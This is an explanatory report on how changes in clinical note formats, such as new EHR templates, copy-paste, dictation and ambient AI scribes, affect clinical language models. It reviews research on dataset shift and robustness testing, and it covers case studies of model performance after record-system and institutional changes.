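# Stress-testing clinical language models against new note templates and ambient dictation

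## How clinical notes are produced and what language models do with them

A clinical note is a written account of a visit or a day in hospital. It records what the patient reported, what the examination found, what the clinician concluded and what should happen next. Hospitals store notes in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that also holds test results, prescriptions and billing data. Other clinicians, billing staff, auditors and researchers read the notes, and language models increasingly process them too. A clinical language model takes clinical notes as input and returns an extraction, a classification, a prediction, a summary or an answer.

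Stress-testing such a model means deliberately giving it notes in an unfamiliar form and checking whether its answers are still correct. Hospitals have reason to do this because their notes keep changing form. A department redesigns its template, doctors start dictating, or the hospital buys software that listens to the visit and drafts the note. The same model that passed its checks on last year's notes may then be processing rather different ones.

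### Typing, templates, copying and dictation

Clinicians type less than half of the text in a typical modern note. In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) studied 2.7 million notes from Oregon Health & Science University and, for the later years, traced the source of each character. In 2018, the average outpatient note was 29.4% typed, 14.7% copied and 55.9% templated.

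An EHR template is a preset layout that fixes a note's headings, default phrases, checkboxes and imported data. The imported data can be bulky. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* describes two teaching hospitals in Seattle where the template automatically pulls medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results into the daily note. Some templates also contain logic. In the family medicine clinic described in *Reducing Preventive-to-E/M Code Conversion Using a Diagnosis-Triggered Documentation Template*, the template inserts a set passage on health care maintenance if the visit diagnoses include "annual physical examination". Rule and colleagues point out that a template's default phrases can add normal examination findings that nobody observed.

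Copying is heaviest where patients stay for days and each note resembles the last. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, analysed 60,127 notes written in one intensive care unit between 2017 and 2022. Residents (doctors in training) copied 50% of their text, took 34% from templates and entered 16% directly. Attending physicians, who supervise them, copied 17%, took 57% from templates and entered 26% directly. The residents' copied share rose from 42% to 56% over the six years, while the hospital stayed with the same EHR vendor. So the form of notes can drift without a product launch that a hospital could plan for.

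Copied text goes out of date, and nothing in the note shows this. Grattan and colleagues give the example of a note recording that a patient was improving and that the plan was to stop dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart. By the time the copied sentence appeared in a later note, the patient had worsened and was back on the drug. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on algorithms that read intensive care notes, treats this as a measurement problem because the algorithm receives the patient's earlier condition labelled as current.

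In dictation, a clinician speaks the note and speech recognition software transcribes it. The clinician still chooses the facts and the sentences, but the software adds transcription errors, which engineers measure by word error rate. It is hard to tell from the figures above how much of a typical note is dictated, because Grattan and colleagues put typed and dictated words together in the "direct" category.

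### The ambient scribe

An ambient scribe is software that records the visit conversation, transcribes it and drafts the note with a language model. Some papers use the confusing term "ambient dictation" for this, although nobody dictates the note. Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025), in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, place ambient scribes within three stages that other researchers outlined in 2018. In the first stage, people write notes with help from dictation and templates. In the second, they share the work with software that turns conversations into summaries. In the third, they leave documentation to the computer except in unusual cases. Leung and colleagues judged that health care had been moving into the second stage over the previous three years.

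Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, takes the machinery apart stage by stage:

1. A microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop picks up the voices and the noise of the room, and the device turns the sound into numbers.
2. Automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns recorded speech into text, produces a transcript. Further processing splits the speech by speaker and labels each one as clinician, patient or someone else.
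3. A language model drafts the note from the transcript, following instructions about the output, such as which note format to use.
4. The clinician reviews the draft, edits it and signs it.

Each stage uses only the output of the previous one. If a doctor sees a rash and doesn't mention it aloud, the transcript won't include it. If the software mixes up the speakers, it can record a doctor's question as something the patient reported.

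The third stage matters most for format, because the note's layout is partly a setting there. Changing the instructions or switching to a newer drafting model can change the look of every later draft. In the fourth stage, clinicians may change the format again. Clinicians in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* described reworking drafts to match their own group's format, and one complained that bold text arrived in the EHR with stray markup around every word. The final note therefore combines the scribe's default style with whatever changes the clinician took the time to make.

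### How far scribes have spread

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), by researchers at Emory University, covers the 2,784 US hospitals that used Epic, the country's largest EHR vendor, in June 2025. Of these, 1,744 (62.6%) belonged to a health system that had installed an ambient scribe or was installing one. This figure can overstate actual use because it includes hospitals whose parent system has started the work, even if none of their own doctors has the tool yet. It also excludes hospitals on other vendors' software, which are more than half of all US hospitals.

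Use per visit is much lower. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomized trial with 238 outpatient physicians, those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot used it in 33.5% of their visits, and those given a rival product, Nabla, used it in 29.5%. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* reports a similar rate on a much larger scale, with scribe use rising from 2.7% of outpatient consultations in September 2024 to about 31% in December 2025. Use was lower in British general practice in August 2025, when 14% of the 1,003 doctors surveyed in *Ambient AI in primary care* said they used a scribe. None of these figures go beyond 2025, and use has probably grown since.

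The per-visit figures matter most for a model that reads notes, because they mean that a hospital with a scribe produces a changing mixture of note types rather than switching from one type to another all at once. TechTarget's *Why one clinic lets physicians choose when & how to use ambient AI* reports that about 126 of some 450 clinicians at Austin Regional Clinic in Texas use the scribe, while others type or dictate, and others rely on templates.

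### What a clinical language model does with the note

The jobs that hospitals give to these models fall into a handful of types. The examples here are illustrations.

- Extraction: the model finds the current dose of a blood thinner in the text and puts it in a table.
- Coding, a form of classification: it reads the note of a visit and proposes the billing code for type 2 diabetes without complications.
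- Risk prediction: it estimates from the discharge note how likely the patient is to be back in hospital within 30 days.
- Question answering: a pharmacist asks whether the patient has ever reacted to penicillin, and the model answers from the notes.
- Summary: it condenses several years of notes into half a page before a first appointment.

AI chart summaries seem to be spreading fastest, though the evidence is self-reported. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 28% of physicians said they used AI to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024. The same share selected "documentation of billing codes, medical charts, or visit notes". That category is unhelpful here because it combines software that reads notes to assign codes with software that writes the notes.

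The scribe and the clinical language model are easy to confuse because both may use a language model, possibly the same one. The scribe writes a note from a conversation, and the clinical language model then uses that note to produce an answer. A hospital can find its scribe's drafts accurate and well written and still not know whether its coding model can handle them. A stress test evaluates the clinical language model, and the scribe is one possible source of that model's errors.

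Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, argue that this link deserves far more attention than it gets. They write that small shifts in a scribe's phrasing, omissions or structured fields can carry through to alerts, billing levels, disease registries and predictive models. Their paper is a commentary, and they did not measure any such effect. They also note that few studies have examined the question.

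### Dataset shift

Statisticians have a general name for the problem. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it now receives. Write x for a note and y for the right answer to the question put to the model. The cases that a hospital sees then follow a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

The first factor, P(x), is how often each kind of note appears. The second, P(y | x), is how likely each answer is given the note. Dataset shift is a change in either factor or both.

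If only P(x) changes, the relationship the model learned between notes and answers still holds. Its accuracy falls only if it handles the newly common notes worse than the old ones, and may even rise if it handles them better. If P(y | x) changes, the same words now point to a different answer, and a model that still interprets them the old way will be wrong more often, however accurately it extracts what the note says.

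A single checkbox can produce either kind of shift. Suppose a model estimates from the notes whether a patient has fallen in the past three months, and the hospital replaces a free-text line about falls with a checkbox that defaults to "no". If clinicians continue to ask every patient and correct the box when necessary, "no" still means that the patient denied falling. The notes now contain "Falls: no" instead of "denies falls", so only the distribution of wordings, P(x), has changed.

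Suppose clinicians are too busy to ask every patient about falls. Of 1,000 invented patients, 100 have fallen. Clinicians ask the same 600 patients under both templates, and falls are equally common among the patients they ask and those they don't. For the other 400, they leave the line blank under the old template and the box untouched under the new one.

| Falls line in the note | Old template: notes | of whom had fallen | New template: notes | of whom had fallen |
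|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| No | 540 | 0 | 940 | 40 |
| Blank | 400 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of a fall given a "no" has risen from zero to 40 in 940, about 4.3%. P(x) has also changed, because there are no longer any blanks. A model that treated "no" as safe and a blank as unknown will now confidently miss 40 of the 100 patients who fell.

Whether P(y | x) changes also depends on whether the hospital is asking about the note or the patient. If it asks what the note records about falls, "no" is the right answer under both templates, because that is what the note records. If it asks about the patient, P(y | x) can change with the template. Extraction tasks often ask about the note, while risk prediction always asks about the patient, so a template change can make risk prediction less accurate without affecting extraction.

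### Format change, content change and the appeal of a simulation

A format change alters a note's layout, wording or length without changing its clinical facts. A content change alters which clinical facts the note contains. The checkbox is a format change for clinicians who ask every patient, but a content change for those who don't, because 400 of their notes now contain a statement that nobody verified. Removing the falls line from the template would also be a content change.

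Whether a change affects only a note's format or also its content determines what counts as a mistake. After a pure format change, the correct answer stays the same, so a model that answers differently for the two versions is wrong on at least one. After a content change, a different answer may be correct. For example, if the new template has no falls line, the model should reply that the note doesn't record falls. Real changes tend to involve both, as when a scribe rewords the note and also leaves out what nobody said aloud.

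If a hospital waits for the new template to go live and then compares the model's accuracy before and after, the model will have been in use on the new notes for weeks or months before any problem is found. The comparison is also hard to interpret, because the patient mix changes over the year and clinicians choose which visits get which kind of note. One urgent care physician at the Austin clinic told TechTarget that he tends to use the scribe for complex cases and may stick with other methods for simple ones. If a model did worse on his scribe notes, the cause could be the scribe's format or the difficulty of the cases.

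A simulation avoids both difficulties. The hospital takes stored notes for which clinicians have already confirmed the right answers, rewrites them in the new template or passes them through simulated dictation, and gives the model both the original and the new version. It can do this before the launch, while there is still time to fix the template or the model. Both versions describe the same patients with the same illnesses, so if the rewriting has kept the facts intact, a difference in the answers comes from the format or from random variation between the model's runs.

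A simulation doesn't show how clinicians will use the new template. Rewriting last year's notes into the checkbox layout reproduces the careful version of the falls example, in which every "no" is a real answer. To reproduce the hurried version, somebody has to guess how many boxes staff will leave untouched, because the old notes don't contain that number.

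## Why a change of format could change a model's answer, and the case that it should not

A doctor who reads the same patient's note in two layouts should reach the same conclusion from both. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this expectation into a definition. Let Z be something that shouldn't influence the answer, here the template, and let X(z) be the note as it would look under template z with everything else unchanged. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for every pair of templates z and z′,

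f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

For each case in a sample, a paired test gives one model the old and the new format and checks whether its answers match. The answers need to match only when nothing but the format has changed.

How a model could fail depends partly on its training. Developers make a locally trained model by adjusting its weights using a hospital's own notes and the known answers to them. A prompted general model receives written instructions and the note, but has not been trained on that hospital's notes. Hospitals may well have both kinds, and *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) still recommends training on notes for its task.

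### Headings and default phrases

A heading can determine what the words below it mean. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) points out that the label "cardiovascular" can appear under the review of systems, which lists the patient's reported symptoms, and under the physical exam, which lists the clinician's findings. "Cardiovascular: irregular heartbeat" could therefore be either a symptom or a finding, depending on the section. If a new template renames "Physical exam" to "Objective", a clinician still knows that the entry is a finding, but a model that relied on the words "Physical exam" may not.

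The error can also arise before the model receives the text, because some systems use separate software to divide the note into sections. According to *Black-Box Segmentation of Electronic Medical Records* (2024), developers can write rules for this based on capital letters, blank lines and cue words, but doing so is slow and error-prone. Language models can also divide notes, but *LLM-Based Section Identifiers Excel on Open Source but Stumble* (2024) found that good results on public notes didn't carry over to real-world ones. *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays* (2026) reduced its training labels to 17 common section types so that the model wouldn't overfit to one facility's headings.

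A template's default phrases can also mislead a model. Suppose a hospital's template for complicated discharges ends with "Transition nurse notified", and patients whose notes use it are readmitted more often than others. A readmission model trained on these notes can learn to associate the sentence with high risk. If a redesign then adds the sentence to every discharge note, the model's risk estimates will rise for patients who are no sicker than before.

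Veitch and colleagues describe two ways such a misleading association gets into training data. One is confounding, where a third factor causes both the cue and the outcome. In the discharge example, severe illness leads to both the special template and readmission. The other is selection, where the way developers chose the training cases links the cue to the outcome.

### Confounding by provenance

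A model can also use the style of a note to infer where it came from. Clinics differ in their templates and in their patients, so a model that recognises the clinic can use that clinic's usual outcome as a shortcut. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) formally defines this problem and illustrates it with social history sections pooled from two sources. Of the 2,528 sections from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington, 41.1% recorded drug abuse, compared with 19.8% of the 1,877 from intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records. The gap probably reflects how researchers sampled the notes, but a model trained on the pooled data can still exploit it.

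Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, give a formula for the shortcut. If some features of a note reveal its source but carry no direct information about the outcome Y, the prediction from those features alone is

P(Y | features) = Σ P(Y | source) · P(source | features)

where the sum runs over the sources. Put in Ding and colleagues' rates, and suppose the layout makes the pain clinic 90% likely. The layout alone then gives a probability of drug abuse of 0.9 × 0.411 + 0.1 × 0.198, or about 39%. If the pain clinic adopts a template that looks like an intensive care discharge note, so that the two likelihoods swap, the figure falls to about 22%. The patients' histories are the same as before. A real model also uses what the note records about drugs, so the effect should be largest where the text is vague.

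The shortcut can fail even if the template stays the same. Tan and colleagues define provenance shift as a change in P(Y | source) between training and use. The urgent care physician in Austin mentioned earlier tends to use his ambient scribe for complex cases. If many doctors did this while a hospital was collecting training data, the scribe's style would become a sign of a sicker patient. Once the doctors started using the scribe for every visit, the model would overestimate the risk of patients with simple complaints.

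Tan and colleagues tested how much trained classifiers rely on the source. They built training sets in which positive cases were about four times as common in one source as in the other, then reversed the ratio in the test set. After the reversal, accuracy in the worst-performing subgroup varied a lot by task. It was 0.37 for predicting death from MIMIC-III notes and 0.83 for the drug abuse task. A full reversal is harsher than most hospitals will meet, so the more useful finding for them is that accuracy on the familiar mix didn't reliably predict accuracy on the reversed one. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend stress-testing a classifier on several mixes before it goes live.

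### Numbers, abbreviations, length and position

A note can record the same measurement as "BP: 120/80" or "blood pressure of 120 over 80", an example given by Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*. They wrote out the vital signs of 200 patients in three ways: as structured data, in one fixed sentence pattern, and in varied phrasing borrowed from real notes. They asked 17 models the same questions about each version, and performance dropped on the version that resembled real notes. Length may explain part of the drop, since that version averaged 1,480 tokens (the word pieces that a model processes) and the structured version averaged 745. Some models fine-tuned on medical data did over 30% worse on numerical questions than the general models they came from.

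The meaning of an abbreviation also depends on context. "MS" can mean mitral stenosis, multiple sclerosis or morphine sulfate. A model trained on a heart clinic's notes may have learned the first meaning but rarely encountered the full term, so a template that spells it out could make the model less accurate even though it makes the note clearer to people. A general model will have learned all three meanings, but it needs context to choose between them, and a new template may move that context elsewhere.

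A template can also keep a fact's wording but move it deep into the note. Suppose the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, used to be in the fourth line and now follows three pages of imported laboratory results. A small classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model, accepts at most 512 tokens, so the software may cut off the dose before the model processes it. Newer general models accept far longer notes but may still give the dose less weight. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites work by Hager and colleagues in which the order of information changed clinical models' performance by 5–18%. *DeVisE* (2025) found that models reacted more strongly to altered vital signs in short template-based notes than in full notes, and suggests that the other information in a full note dilutes the vital signs.

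### Local training and prompting

The table below follows from how each type of model is made, and a direct comparison could prove parts of it wrong.

| Mechanism | Locally trained model | Prompted general model |
|---|---|---|
| Section headings | Affected if it learned to rely on the old headings | Affected if the new heading is unusual or far from its text |
| Default phrases as cues | Affected | Hasn't learned local cues, but may believe a default that nobody checked |
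| Confounding by provenance | Affected | Probably unaffected, unless the prompt contains local cases with answers |
| Numbers, units and abbreviations | Affected | Affected |
| Length and position | Affected, sometimes because the software cuts the note short | Affected |

General models may differ in which formats they handle best. In *REACT-LLM* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini got its best results with the encoding of patient records that gave Alibaba's Qwen3-235B its worst. The researchers suggest that each model performs best with formats that were common in its original training data, which is plausible but hard to check because companies rarely publish that data. If they are right, a hospital can't assume that a template that suits one general model will suit another.

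### The argument that decline cannot be assumed

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that hospitals have carried over an assumption from older software, and that this assumption doesn't fit general language models. Developers trained the older models for one task, such as predicting sepsis, on data from a defined population. Such a model always fits its training population too closely, so its accuracy will decline as populations and outcomes change, and it makes sense to monitor each model for that decline.

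A general language model is not trained for one particular patient population. It can summarise a hospital's notes even though nobody trained it to do so. Most clinical tasks probably lie outside its training data from the start, so a new patient population or hospital doesn't take it out of a setting where it was reliable. It therefore "cannot be assumed" that the model will perform worse because the population differs from the one in its training data. Kellogg and colleagues instead expect problems from prompts, outdated knowledge, cultural change and the setting in which people use the model.

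They then propose capability-based monitoring. A capability is a general function, such as summarisation or information extraction, that many tasks share. Hospitals would group tasks by capability and monitor each group together, because checking hundreds of tasks separately is impractical and can hide shared weaknesses. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model for hospital course summaries, ambient documentation and patients' discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in each, but too rarely to stand out. When the hospital pools the reports, it finds that the errors occur with inputs above a certain length, and one fix for long inputs improves all three tasks.

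Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, give some evidence that modern models handle changes of format well. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the apparent sensitivity to the template came from rigid scoring, which rejected correct answers when they were worded unexpectedly. A hospital's scoring script would make the same mistake if it accepted "type 2 diabetes" but not "T2DM".

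Still, an answer in the wrong form can be a real failure inside a hospital's software. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) shows a case in which, after the prompt was reworded, the model still diagnosed chronic lung disease correctly but ignored the required field names. A doctor would understand the answer, but a program that looks for it in a field called "answer" would not find it.

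Some of the best-known evidence against robustness is rather old. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recounts a finding by Sclar and colleagues that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, varied by up to 76 percentage points with small changes in prompt format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes prompt sensitivity as well documented, but much of the work it cites dates from 2024. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports a stricter test, which used only rewritten triage cases where the rewriting hadn't changed the majority verdict of clinicians. GPT-4o's accuracy on one set still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the text had an uncertain tone. The drop is hard to attribute to a change of content, though GPT-4o is no longer a current model and the test changed the tone rather than the template.

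Much of this research varies the instructions rather than the note. The model processes both as one text, so changes to the note seem likely to have similar effects, though their size could differ. Murin's *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) found that rewording the instructions changed the main admission category on about one in eight discharge summaries, while switching models changed it on close to half. Murin had no reference answers, so these figures measure disagreement rather than error. They suggest that a hospital shouldn't replace its model and its template in the same month if it wants to know which one caused a problem.

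### What capability-based monitoring still requires

Kellogg and colleagues expect a general model to behave differently across populations, "in ways that are not necessarily predictable", and they list robustness to variation in input style among the properties that shape its performance. Their table of things to monitor includes "input robustness and feature drift", which covers stability under changing prompts and data quality, and they mark it as a priority for all eight capabilities. So although they argue against presuming that a model will get worse, they don't justify presuming that it will stay the same. If the effect of a new template is unpredictable, the hospital has to measure it.

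The framework from Kellogg and colleagues (2026) allows for such measurements. In the peer-reviewed version, they write that monitoring after launch doesn't replace a model's initial evaluation, and that some very high-risk uses need individual oversight. They also recommend keeping a database of example inputs for every workflow, so that staff can confirm a shared fault and check that a fix works. Adding old and new versions of each note would make that database close to a stress-test suite.

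Pooling tasks works less well when a fault affects only one of them. Suppose ten extraction tasks of equal volume are each 95% accurate, and then a new template renames the social history heading. If accuracy on smoking status falls to 75% and the other nine tasks are unaffected, overall accuracy falls only to 93%, which staff could easily mistake for noise. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) gives some reason to expect uneven effects across tasks, though it compares factual questions with questions about beliefs and isn't about medicine.

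### Writing a robustness specification

A hospital can't test every possible change to a note, so it has to choose which ones to test. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, propose that it start with the task, deciding which measure of performance it needs to protect and which realistic changes could damage it. The resulting list of priorities is a robustness specification, and each item should lead to a few quantitative tests. Developers often do much less. Of the more than 50 biomedical models that Xian and colleagues examined, about 31.4% came with no robustness assessment, and only 5.9% had been tested on deliberately shifted data.

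Xian and colleagues contrast their approach with tests that allow any change within a mathematical limit, such as a maximum number of altered characters. Such limits suit clinical notes poorly. Changing "5 mg" to "6 mg" alters one character and changes the correct answer, while moving the whole medication list alters thousands of characters without changing it.

They give worked specifications for a pharmacy chatbot and an assistant for radiology reports. The same method works for a model that extracts a patient's current warfarin dose from an outpatient note. The measure to protect is the share of notes for which the model returns the right dose and frequency, with a separate count of wrong doses because they are more dangerous than blanks. A specification might then read:

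1. The dose appears under "Medications", under "Current meds" or in the plan. The answer stays the same.
2. The note gives the dose as "5 mg", "five milligrams" or "one 5 mg tablet". The answer stays the same.
3. The dose comes before or after several pages of imported results. The answer stays the same.
4. The template adds the default phrase "continue current medications" but gives no dose. The model answers that the note doesn't record one.
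5. A copied paragraph contains last month's dose and today's plan contains a new one. The model returns the new dose.
6. A dictated note contains an implausible dose, such as 50 mg a day. The model flags it for a person to check.

The first three items describe format changes and the others concern content. Confounding by provenance isn't on the list because the right dose should be in the note whichever clinic wrote it, but it would belong near the top of a specification for a readmission model. Writing one specification per task is less repetitive than it might seem, since the hospital can reuse the tests of headings, numbers and length for other extraction tasks.

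### Predictions that data could separate

If learned local cues are the main danger, a locally trained model should lose accuracy on a new template while a prompted general model loses little. If Kellogg and colleagues are right, the general model's answers may still change, but not consistently for the worse. The flip rate, the share of paired cases in which the answer changes, isn't enough to distinguish these outcomes. Suppose 78 answers flip in 1,000 pairs. Accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points if 40 go from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right, but by 6.2 points if the split is 70 and 8.

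A second comparison would show whether the new template is unfamiliar or just harder. Researchers could train one model on notes in template A and another on notes in template B, then test both on the same cases in both templates. If learned cues matter most, each model will do better on its own template. If template B is harder because it is longer or makes the key fact harder to find, both models will do worse on B, and a prompted general model probably will too.

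The two views also differ on where errors should appear. A weakness in a shared capability, such as handling long notes, should affect many tasks that use the same model, while a lost cue should affect only the tasks that depended on it, as in the smoking example. A hospital that looks only at pooled results could miss errors from a lost cue.

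## What happened to models when real records changed

When a hospital replaces its record system, researchers can test a model on records from before and after the change if they know which records are which. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, whose intensive care records make up MIMIC-III, switched its record system from CareVue to MetaVision in 2008. The public version of MIMIC-III shifts every patient's dates to protect privacy, so most researchers can't use it to test models year by year. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained restricted access to the real years, so they could train models on earlier patients and test them on later ones, as a hospital has to do in practice.

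### A record system that renamed its measurements

Nestor and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC shows how well a model ranks patients by risk. Pick at random one patient who died and one who survived, and call their risk scores s₁ and s₀. Then

AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ · P(s₁ = s₀)

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two patients who died had scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three survivors had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs, and the patient who died has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay at 0.83 if a new template raised every score by 0.1, even though more patients would cross the alert threshold.

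The data covered 21,877 intensive care stays, with 181 laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours of each. The researchers used logistic regression, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and two neural networks for time series, LSTM and GRU-D, to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would last more than three days. For each test year from 2003 onwards, they trained the models on all the earlier years.

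The table gives the largest fall in AUROC for predicting death, from the first test year to any later year.

| Model | Original measurement codes | Codes grouped by clinical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

For length of stay, the random forest's largest fall was 0.10 with the original codes and 0.03 with the grouped ones.

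The two record systems used different codes for the same measurements. Heart rate was item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision. After the switch to MetaVision, the column that a CareVue-trained model used for heart rate was empty, and the heart rates appeared in a column that had been empty during training. To fix this, Nestor and colleagues used expert knowledge to sort the 181 codes into 68 clinical groups and converted the values to common units. They put both heart rate codes in one group and several ways of measuring blood glucose in another.

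Repairs that took less effort worked less well. Grouping the codes automatically by their names helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two. Yearly retraining was slow to help, and after about two years of new data only GRU-D had begun to recover. A hospital that relies on retraining may therefore get poor predictions for a long time.

The usual way of testing a model would have hidden much of the problem. With the original codes, the random forest scored 0.82 when the researchers shuffled all the years together before splitting them into training and test data, but averaged 0.76 when they tested it only on later years. With the grouped codes, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

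Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, write only that the new record system "coincided with" the drop in AUROC. Patients and treatments could also have changed in 2008. But the grouped and ungrouped data describe the same patients in the same years, so any such change affected both. Grouping cut the random forest's largest fall from 0.29 to 0.06, so most of that fall probably came from the codes. Grouping also left fewer gaps in the data, which may explain some of the improvement.

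These results don't show how much accuracy a clinical language model would lose, because the data contained no notes and the models were much older and simpler. A new code is also harder for a model to handle than a new heading. A model can't interpret the number 220045 if it never appeared in the training data, but a language model has probably learned from other text what "Objective" means in a clinical note.

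### Notes from another hospital

Researchers working with clinical text have more often tested a model at a second hospital than followed one hospital through a change in its records. The second hospital has its own templates and often its own EHR, so testing there resembles testing a format change, but the patients and doctors are different too.

In *Development and evaluation of an interoperable natural language processing system*, Chapman, Peterson and colleagues (2022) built software to find diagnoses of pneumonia in notes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which uses an EHR called VistA. They then ran it on notes from the University of Utah, which uses Epic. The software uses 782 hand-written rules, not a language model, to find mentions of pneumonia, check for phrases such as "ruled out" and identify the section each mention is in.

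They scored it by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the software's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 scores below are percentages, each based on 100 test notes.

| Type of note | VA | Utah, unchanged software | Utah, with 34 added rules |
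|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 87.1 | 89.3 | 91.7 |
| Radiology | 82.0 | 87.9 | 93.1 |
| Discharge summary | 90.1 | 76.8 | 83.4 |

The software performed well on Utah's emergency and radiology notes, but not on its discharge summaries. Recall on the discharge summaries barely changed, from 93.0% to 92.7%, but precision fell from 88.3% to 65.5%, so about a third of the software's positive results for pneumonia were wrong.

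Chapman and colleagues reviewed the errors one by one and found that the most common cause at both institutions was a section heading that the software missed or misclassified. For example, the original rules didn't include Utah's heading "Patient Active Problem List Diagnosis". Most of the added rules dealt with headings. Renaming a heading in a note template would be expected to cause the same kind of failure.

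Utah's discharge summaries were also longer, and their "Hospital Course" section typically gave much more background, including diagnoses that doctors had considered and later rejected. The software often mistook one of these for the final diagnosis, even after the researchers added the rules. New headings couldn't fix this because the notes differed in content as well as format. A hospital could run into the same problem without changing any headings if its new template encourages doctors to write a fuller history.

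The researchers also fine-tuned a BERT model on the VA notes, but they didn't test it in Utah. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence about language models in *A Cross-institutional Evaluation on Breast Cancer Phenotyping NLP Algorithms*. They moved CancerBERT, which extracts eight facts about a breast cancer, such as tumour size and cancer stage, from clinical notes and pathology reports, from the University of Minnesota to the Mayo Clinic.

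When the researchers ran the Minnesota language model on Mayo's documents without changing it, its F1 was 0.864 across all the facts. Two older types of model, also moved without changes, scored about 0.80 and 0.78. Fine-tuning the Minnesota model on roughly 100 annotated Mayo documents raised its F1 to 0.925. A CancerBERT model trained only at Mayo reached 0.932.

Scores for individual facts varied widely around the average. The unchanged Minnesota model scored 0.942 on the type of hormone receptor but 0.745 on tumour size. Doctors can word a size in many more ways, and the two sites' wordings for it overlapped less. Across the eight facts, Zhou and colleagues found that CancerBERT tended to lose more accuracy where the two hospitals' wordings were less alike (a correlation of −0.71). Eight facts are too few to confirm this pattern, but the result suggests a redesign that keeps the wording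 of the key facts may do less harm than one that changes it.

The researchers also simulated the move from Minnesota to Mayo by replacing key phrases in Minnesota's test notes with randomly chosen Mayo phrases of the same category. The Minnesota model scored 0.616 on these notes, far below its 0.864 on real Mayo documents. Random replacement creates combinations that no doctor would write, such as a phrase that doesn't fit the sentence around it. A carelessly designed stress test can therefore make a model look much worse than it would be on real notes.

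### Notes from another specialty

A change in who writes the notes can affect a model more than a change of hospital. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fine-tuned BERT-like models on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists to determine whether a patient was seizure-free and to extract how often seizures occurred and when the last one was. They then tested the models on notes by other doctors in the same health system and by epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan.

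The models' agreement with human reviewers on whether patients were seizure-free fell by 0.17 on notes by general neurologists and by a further 0.12 on notes by doctors outside neurology. It fell by only 0.12 on the Michigan specialists' notes. The models extracted seizure frequency and the date of the last seizure about as accurately in Michigan as in Pennsylvania. The general neurologists and the doctors outside neurology worked at the same Pennsylvania institution as the specialists who had written the training notes, but they wrote about epilepsy differently and often more briefly. For this task, the specialists' way of describing epilepsy seems to have mattered more than the hospital's note layout.

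The researchers still had to adjust for layout. The original software selected the relevant passage by looking for headings such as "History of Present Illness", which some Michigan notes lacked, so they added other phrases that mark the start of the epilepsy history. Even then, only 85% of the selected passages contained all the correct information. Without the added phrases, the models would have received less of the relevant text, and anyone testing the whole system might have mistaken the selection software's errors for the models' own.

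F1 for seizure frequency was 0.12 higher on notes by doctors outside neurology than on the specialists' notes, but the improvement was misleading. Only 7% of the notes from outside neurology gave a seizure frequency, compared with 36% of the specialists' notes, and the models were good at recognising when there was nothing to extract. When a frequency was present, they did worse than on the specialists' notes. The same could happen at a hospital if a new template dropped a field. The model's average score could rise because more notes lacked the fact, while it became less reliable on the notes that still contained it.

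### Template text before and after a switch

Fu, Vassilaki and colleagues (2022), in *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions*, come closer to showing the effect of a template. They studied notes from three institutions that moved to Epic in 2017 or 2018 and looked for statements about daily activities such as dressing and bathing. Much of this text came from templates, questionnaires and electronic forms, which they call instrument-assisted documentation.

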